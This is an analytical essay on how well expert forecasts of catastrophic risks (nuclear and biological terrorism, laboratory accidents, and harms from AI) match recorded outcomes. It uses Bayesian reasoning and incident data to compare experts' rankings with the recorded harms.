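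The survey ranked attacks by probability, not expected harm. The dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, came first, and more than a quarter of the documents that later cited the survey mentioned that result. But if a dirty bomb would kill 100 people and a nuclear explosion 100,000, the survey's average ten-year probabilities imply 40 expected deaths from a dirty bomb and 29,200 from a nuclear explosion. Someone who accepted all the survey's estimates could therefore still consider nuclear attack a far greater risk.

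According to Booker and colleagues, none of the four kinds of attack had occurred by 2024. Chemical attacks are the least clear case, because insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths.

### What one quiet decade shows

It is tempting to conclude that the experts were wrong, but a single decade without a nuclear attack is weak evidence. Suppose one expert had given such an attack a 30% chance and another had given it 3%. The first expected a quiet decade with a probability of 70%, the second with a probability of 97%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds between the two forecasts by the ratio of those probabilities:

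new odds = old odds × (0.97 ÷ 0.70) = old odds × 1.39

Someone who began by trusting the two experts equally should now be 58% confident in the lower forecast and 42% in the higher one. The same calculation for other forecasts gives:

| Forecast for the decade | Chance of no attack | Shift in the odds towards an expert who said 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.94 |
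| 100% | 0% | Decisive |

Only the four respondents who had been certain of an attack were definitely wrong. It would take more than nine decades without an attack to shift the odds by a factor of 20 in favor of the expert who said 3% over the one who said 30%. A single attack would have shifted the odds tenfold the other way, and it would take about seven decades without an attack to cancel that shift.

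Booker and colleagues made a similar calculation, for illustration only, starting from the whole distribution of answers. The quiet decade lowered the average estimate from 29.2% to 23.2%. They still describe the experts as poor predictors, which is hard to justify from one outcome. Their stronger test treats the 20 years after the survey as four five-year trials. If a forecast of 25% had been right for each period, the chance of four quiet periods in a row would have been only 32%. But the respondents forecast only the first five and ten years, and the risk may have changed since then.

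Combining the four kinds of attack gives a somewhat better test. Lugar suggested that the combined risk over ten years was as high as 70%, though he didn't explain how he reached that figure. That implies a 30% chance of a decade with no attack. Someone who had put the combined risk at 7% would have put that chance at 93%, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by about three to one.

The experts' pessimism is clearest in their answers to a Lugar question that few people cite, which asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median expert expected two more within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which tested its first nuclear device in 2006, has done so since, while 60 of the 63 experts who answered the twenty-year question had expected at least two. One respondent was already calling the survey's findings "pessimistic" in Arms Control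 Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). Comparing the predicted and actual counts shows how far off the experts were, which isn't possible for a yes-or-no event. But these errors don't prove that the experts were equally wrong about terrorists.

An annual forecast is easier to test than one for a decade. *Framing the Questions*, by Scouras, collects individual estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism, which range from under 1% in ten years (David Albright, a specialist on nuclear proliferation) to between 10% and 20% a year (the physicist Richard Garwin). A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2007) thought Garwin's 20% was about ten times too high. No attack occurred in the next 19 years. The chance of that was 1.4% if the risk was 20% a year and 68% if it was 2%, so the outcome was nearly 50 times as likely under the blogger's estimate. This comparison assumes that Garwin's figure,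 which he gave for the coming year, applied to later years too.

People who saw a danger firsthand and know the outcome can still disagree about how likely disaster was. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to war at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100.

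Some critics suspect that the survey's experts had incentives to overestimate the danger. In the appendix to the 2024 study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued that a greater risk makes arms experts' knowledge more valuable and so increases their prominence and funding. Of the respondents, 79% thought their own country spent too little on nonproliferation and none thought it spent too much, which is equally consistent with self-interest and with a sincere belief that the danger was great. The appendix also quotes Edieal Pinker, who noted that 62% of respondents had put the ten-year nuclear risk between 10% and 50%, and that the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom.

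Despite these problems, writers used the survey's results in 105 of the 119 documents that cited it, either uncritically or in spite of their own doubts. Booker and colleagues found little evidence that the survey had changed anyone's mind or any policy.

### Accidents with enhanced pathogens

Laboratory accidents should be easier to estimate than attacks, because laboratories keep records and nobody is trying to cause an accident. Yet in 2014 and 2015, scientists' estimates of the accident risk from one kind of research differed by a factor of millions. The research makes flu viruses more transmissible to learn how a pandemic might begin, and the US government had paused its funding for it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch welcomed the pause in Scientific American. He doubted the benefits of the research because existing methods had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a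 pandemic.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of work in one high-containment laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, this meant an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Both figures are based on the 0.1% probability, and the lower one would be 200 at 0.01%.

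Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done some of the research, used the same kind of accident data and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. His estimate of the probability was at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

Much of the gap between the risk estimates comes from the laboratories they cover. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of high-containment laboratories in general. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) lowered his risk estimate to account for extra precautions at his own laboratory, including special training, protective equipment and staff vaccination. Both could be partly right, because one laboratory may be much safer than the average. But a government that funds many laboratories needs to know their combined risk, most of which may come from the least careful ones.

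Multiplying the effects of safeguards can make such a risk look extremely small. If seven safeguards each cut the risk tenfold and fail independently, together they cut it by a factor of ten million. The reduction is far smaller if one cause, such as careless management, can defeat several at once. A possible error in the analysis can also matter more than the calculated risk, as with the Reactor Safety Study. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the bottom of the critics' range, the overall risk is at least one in a million, about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

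The two sides also disagreed about what the accident records could prove. US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. Fouchier accepted that the records had limitations but considered them the most recent account available. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), the two critics agreed that none of the reported infections was viral, but argued that a record of zero sets only an upper limit on the rate. If accidents happen at a rate r per laboratory-year, the chance of none in n laboratory-years is about

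P(no accidents) = e^(−rn)

which falls to 5% when rn is 3. Zero accidents in 1,000 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000. By the same rule, confirming a rate of one in 33 billion from experience alone would take about 100 billion accident-free laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that viral infections had occurred in laboratories in several other countries, including Britain and Singapore, and that laboratories often fail to report them.

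Their objections make Fouchier's figure unusable as an estimate of the total risk. Their own upper estimate of 1.4 billion deaths, about a fifth of humanity at the time, is also doubtful because nobody had shown that a virus from this research could kill so many people.

A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was closer to the critics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries, giving 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Even at 0.8%, the chance of no such pandemic in a decade would be 92%, so events probably haven't settled the dispute by now. The record since 2015 is also unclear because experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from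 a laboratory. The US government ended its funding pause in 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually.

### Estimating attacks by people who adapt

The US review also had to consider whether published research could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) pointed out that this depends first on how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security at all. They asked specialists about this in a Delphi study and described this kind of assessment as "fraught with uncertainty". Because there have been so few attacks to learn from, any agreement among the specialists would be little evidence that they were right. The same problem applies to the estimate in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that certain advances in AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused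 by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

The US Department of Homeland Security had already tried to calculate the risk from biological attacks in detail, in a 2006 assessment that ranked 28 pathogens. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, and computer models estimated the consequences. The department then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support.

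The most important objection was that the assessment gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were earthquakes. Members of the review committee made this complaint in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Unlike earthquakes, terrorists may respond to a city's defenses by attacking a different city.

Models that treat attack probabilities as fixed can overstate the benefit of protecting a target. Suppose an attack on target A would kill 1,000 people, an attack on target B would kill 800, and experts think terrorists have an 80% chance of choosing A. The expected toll of an attack is then 960 deaths. If the government makes A completely safe and the model keeps the chance of an attack on B at 20%, the expected toll falls to 160, an 83% reduction. Real attackers would probably switch to B and kill 800, so the true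 reduction is 17%.

Parnell and colleagues also argued that this method would have dismissed the attacks of September 11, 2001 as insignificant, because multiplying the small probabilities of each choice, such as using hijacked planes and targeting the World Trade Center, gives a tiny number. This argument is weaker. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening each year, would kill 3,000 people and could follow any of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each scenario accounts for only 0.3 expected deaths a year, but together they account for 300. The method fails when analysts look at each scenario separately or leave many of them out.

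The committee wanted models that identify which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims, given the defences they can see. Such models better account for terrorists switching attacks in response to defences, but analysts must guess the terrorists' aims. The department promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt credible and substantiated criticisms.

The committee unanimously rejected the assessment as a basis for decisions, but its report still called bioterrorism "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era". The committee based this claim on the potential severity, citing the possibility of millions of casualties, and didn't offer a better probability estimate.

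### Counterterrorism spending and expected harm

If nobody knows the probability of an attack, it is still possible to ask how high it would have to be to justify the money spent on preventing it. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart did this in their 2011 book *Terror, Security, and Money*. They calculated that the United States had spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after September 11 than it would have at earlier levels. To justify the extra $75 billion or so a year, they argued, the measures would have had to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. In their approach, a security measure is worth its cost if

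p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly probability of a successful attack without the measure, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes and C is the measure's yearly cost.

Others have used similar reasoning to criticise biodefence spending. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* describes how one critic, Klotz, multiplied the probability of biological attacks, pandemics and common diseases by the deaths each would cause, then compared the results with government funding.

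One could reply that small bombs are the wrong test, because the money is meant to prevent something far worse. The table assumes that a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $5 trillion and applies the formula to estimates that Scouras collected, including those of William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher.

| Estimate of nuclear terrorism | Yearly probability | Expected loss a year | Share of the risk that $75 billion a year must remove |
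|---|---|---|---|
| Albright: under 1% in 10 years | Under 0.1% | Under $5 billion | Cannot break even |
| Bunn: 29% in 10 years | 3.4% | $170 billion | 45% |
| Perry: 50% in 10 years | 6.7% | $335 billion | 22% |
| Garwin: 10% to 20% a year | 10% to 20% | $500 billion to $1 trillion | 8% to 15% |

The budget is therefore wasteful if Albright's estimate is right but a bargain if Garwin's is. Mueller would reject all but the first estimate, since he put the chance that any one attempt would succeed at less than one in a million. Even a high probability of nuclear terrorism wouldn't justify the whole budget, because much of it paid for measures, such as screening airline passengers, that do little against a nuclear bomb. Mueller and Stewart's method is most useful when applied to one measure at a time.

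A second reply is that visible security deters attacks, and nobody counts the attacks it deters. A decision model by von Winterfeldt (2014) for protecting airliners against missiles includes this effect. Under one set of assumptions, countermeasures deter half of all attempts and defeat 80% of the rest, which leaves a tenth of the original risk. Without deterrence, a fifth would remain. Deterrence is a real benefit, but the country gains much less if the deterred attackers choose a train station instead.

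Fear also does harm, and von Winterfeldt's model accounts for public worry and for passengers who stop flying. Scouras likewise argues that analysts often overlook the harm done by the reaction to an attack. Counting that harm makes prevention more valuable, but also calm public communication and a restrained response, which may cost much less than stopping every attack. As these replies show, comparing budgets with past deaths is too simple, but that doesn't mean the extra $75 billion a year was well spent.

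September 11 clearly moved budgets. Whether it changed experts' rankings is less certain, because no survey seems to have asked the same specialists the same questions before and after. Scouras writes that every nuclear issue except terrorism "took a back seat in national security planning" after the attacks, and 79% of Lugar's respondents thought terrorists more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. But the goal they most often put first was securing or destroying weapons and materials, especially those of the former Soviet Union, which a programme that Lugar had helped to create had been doing since 1991. (Some may have been influenced by knowing who was asking.)

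Vividness alone may not explain any change in rankings. The attacks were also evidence that a terrorist group was willing and able to kill thousands of people at once, a good reason to raise the estimated risk. The anthrax letters sent to US politicians and journalists that autumn were more misleading. Many people took them as proof that terrorists could carry out a catastrophic biological attack, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the anthrax appears to have come from an American biodefence laboratory, whose capabilities were far beyond those of any terrorist group.

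## Recorded harm from AI compared with expert rankings

Several organisations now collect reports of harm from AI year after year, and these can be compared with expert rankings. On the whole, experts do not worry most about the risks that have already done the most damage. Fraud has the best-documented losses, yet it ranked outside the top five for both severity and concern in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

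The difference between the panel's rankings and recorded harm doesn't necessarily mean the panel was mistaken. The panel was judging the five years to 2030, whereas records cover the past, and some kinds of harm are much easier to record than others.

### How the records are made

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes reports from the public and specialists. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database records public allegations without ruling on every factual claim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written after seven years of this work, concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and extent is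 unavoidable. The number of entries is a poor measure of harm because an entry may describe anything from a fake photograph to a death.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to score the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), now in 13 categories of harm. The Initiative reports that these scores agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* calls the tracker a proof of concept.

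The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems generating video, voices or images now account for about half of all incidents. Incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But many more people were using AI by then, and the initiative's tracker doesn't count how often AI is used, so these trends can't show whether AI became more dangerous per use.

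The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, uses news reports to track harm from AI. Its monitor draws on a service that scans over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor covers both incidents, in which AI did harm, and hazards, in which it could have. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. News coverage can be a very poor guide to how many people a danger kills, as the 1970s studies of homicide and disease found. Experts also read the news, so a match between their rankings and the monitor's counts would be weak evidence that either was right.

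The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Cyber-enabled fraud accounted for over $17.7 billion of those losses and about 453,000 of the complaints. About 4% of total losses were linked to AI. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) notes that the FBI's report for 2025 was the first in its annual series to include a section on AI fraud, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

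The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, almost the same as the $39,100 for cyber-enabled fraud in general. This could be because AI helps criminals reach more people without taking more from each, or because victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI and mention it more or less at random. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out victims who never complained, whose number is unknown, according to CyberScoop.

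### Eight risks side by side

The last column gives each risk's place among the Delphi study's 24 risks, using the closest category on its list.

| Risk | Recorded harm | Quality of the record | Place by severity / concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | Fair for reported US losses, poor for the total | 6th or lower / 6th or lower |
| Discrimination | Wrongful arrests and other individual cases | Poor; no total exists | 6th or lower / 6th or lower |
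| Misinformation | Many fake videos, voices and images | Good for examples, poor for their effects | 5th (false information) / 3rd (disinformation) |
| Harm to chatbot users | Deaths that families blame on chatbots in lawsuits | Poor; few cases, with the cause in dispute | 20th / 8th (overreliance) |
| Military use | About 120 children killed in one strike in Iran | Deaths reported, AI's role in dispute | Joint 1st / 1st (weapons and cyberattacks) |
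| Cyberattack | Sharp rise in attacks in autumn 2026 | Fair for the trend, poor for losses | Joint 1st / 1st (same category) |
| Biological misuse | No known mass-casualty attack | Empty | Joint 1st / 1st (same category) |
| Loss of control | No known large-scale harm | Empty for catastrophes | 6th or lower / 6th or lower (misalignment) |

Recorded harms don't form a single ranking to compare with the experts' ranking, because nobody has a common unit for dollars lost, deaths and wrongful arrests. Fraud ranks first by dollars lost, but military use may rank first by deaths in a single event.

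The experts' column is also less precise than it looks. Military use, cyberattack and biological misuse share a place because the Delphi study put them in one category, although their records of harm differ greatly. An expert who chose that category might have been thinking of malware that criminals already use or of a pathogen nobody has made. The table therefore can't show whether the panel ranked biological misuse, which has no recorded harm, above fraud.

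Past cases seem to bring experts' estimates closer together. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel disagreed more about the severity of misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical rates, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

Comparing severity codes directly would be misleading, even though the MIT tracker and the Delphi study both based their scales on the same taxonomy of harm. The tracker scores one incident at a time, while the Delphi panel judged all the harm a risk might cause in five years. On the Delphi scale, a typical AI-related loss of $39,900 is "minor", but a year's worth of these losses, totaling $893 million, is "severe". Frequent small harms will therefore look much milder in the tracker than in the experts' answers, even if the experts would give every incident the same score as the tracker.

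### What the counts miss

Incident databases record events with a date and a victim, and many harms have neither. At one point the MIT AI Risk Initiative had found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. The Delphi panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. A data centre's yearly emissions would never appear in the database as an incident, so the low count isn't evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, though it may have been.

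Victims of discrimination often don't know they are victims, because a rejected applicant for a job or loan rarely learns whether software made the decision or how it treated other applicants. One Delphi panellist was sure that unintentional bias in areas such as recruitment, insurance and lending would cost more than $2 billion a year, but gave no calculation. If the panellist is right, such bias costs over twice as much as the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI. But the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud would make fraud the larger cost, so the order depends on whose guess is used.

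Other harms have several causes. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, alleging that chatbots contributed to relatives' suicides. A court may be able to decide whether a company was negligent in one case, but chatbots' total effect on suicide is much harder to measure. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be about 90,000 suicides a year among a billion chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots changed the rate by 1% in either direction, the number of deaths would rise or fall by 900 a year, and no incident database could detect the change. Yet at $10 million per death, 900 deaths are equivalent to a loss of $9 billion, ten times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI.

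An expert may therefore be right to rank harm to chatbot users higher than the few known cases suggest, though the record can't confirm it. Large studies comparing similar people with and without access to chatbots would be far more useful than a longer list of cases.

### The Minab school strike

The most serious case in the table is one of the hardest to attribute. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

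Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

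If officers using the same outdated intelligence would have chosen the same building without AI, AI did not add to the death toll. But if an officer with more time for each target would have noticed the school, the speed of the process contributed to the deaths, even if the software worked as designed.

AI can increase the number of wrong targets simply by speeding up selection. Suppose officers without AI choose 200 targets a day and get one in 200 wrong. If they choose 1,000 a day with AI and make mistakes at the same rate, the number of wrong targets rises from one a day to five. If AI also cut the error rate to one in 2,000, there would be only one wrong target every two days. Investigating a single strike can't show which case is closer to the truth, because that would take error rates for many strikes, with and without AI.

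Minab is good evidence that AI-assisted warfare can be involved in more than a hundred deaths at once, enough to count as "severe" on the Delphi scale, but it is little help in estimating how many deaths AI adds. It is a good reason to move military use up the list of risks to investigate and to give it its own category. If the Pentagon's findings eventually clear the software, experts should move military use only partway back down, because the question about speed would remain.

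### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Biological misuse and loss of control have caused no known catastrophe. As with laboratory accidents, a record of zero sets only an upper limit on the rate. For an event with the same probability p every year, the limit at the 95% level after n quiet years is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without an event | Highest yearly probability still allowed |
|---|---|
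| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with one happening about every four years on average. A forecast above 26% a year clearly conflicts with the record, but the 26% is not an estimate of the risk. Serious forecasts of an AI catastrophe are far lower. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% chance by 2050, which is less than 0.1% a year, and it would take over 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule that out.

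The formula also assumes that every year is alike. AI systems in 2016 could not have given anyone useful help with a pathogen, so the absence of an AI-assisted epidemic that year is irrelevant to the risk from today's models. If only the last two years are relevant, the limit is 78%, which is so high that the record rules out almost nothing.

Counting attempts would be much more informative than counting years. If 1,000 people had tried to make a biological weapon with AI's help and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.3%. But nobody knows how many people have tried, since those who fail have good reason to keep quiet.

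An empty record of harm should therefore leave a ranking roughly where it was. Experts who rank loss of control first or last need other evidence, such as tests of what models can do.

### Cyberattacks enter the record

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, became a visible trend within a few months in 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

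Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure also includes breaches that didn't. If AI explained only half of the increase, AI-assisted breaches would still have been over three times as common as all such breaches in the spring. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

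The earlier record gave little hint of this. Ransomware losses reported to the FBI for 2025, with or without AI, came to just over $32 million, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). When that figure appeared in April, a ranking by reported losses would have put ransomware far below fraud, and by October that ranking would have seemed to underrate ransomware. The Delphi panel had put weapons and cyberattacks first a year before the rise, but it deserves only a little credit because nobody knows how many of the experts had cyberattacks in mind.

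The new evidence should move cyberattack well up any ranking of immediate harms, but it should raise estimates of a cyber catastrophe by less. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Suppose an expert had given a 50% chance that criminals would adopt AI agents widely, and a 4% chance that an attack would cause a catastrophe if they did. The combined probability was 2%. The autumn's attacks showed that criminals are adopting the agents, so the first number is now close to 100%. The attacks hardly tested whether agents can defeat strong defences, so the second number stays at 4% and the combined probability rises to about 4%.

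### A trial with 153 novices

Waiting for a similar rise in biological attacks would be too dangerous, because the first successful one might be the catastrophe. The next best evidence comes from experiments. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

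Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. With AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

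The result is only somewhat reassuring, because so few people finished that the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, a ratio of 2.25, which is within that range. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an upper limit of 2.6.

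The trial is probably better evidence about the difficulty of the work. Without AI, only about half as many people succeeded as the forecasters had expected, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that alone. AI models' good scores on written biology tests evidently don't translate directly into help with laboratory work, so forecasts that rely on them may be too high.

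The trial should lower the estimated risk from untrained people using the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about attackers with scientific training or the more capable models released since, and it is no evidence about how many people an epidemic would kill. An expert who halved the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic because of the trial would move it down the ranking only if the risk below it had at least half its original expected toll. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would improve the probability estimate more than another year without an attack would.
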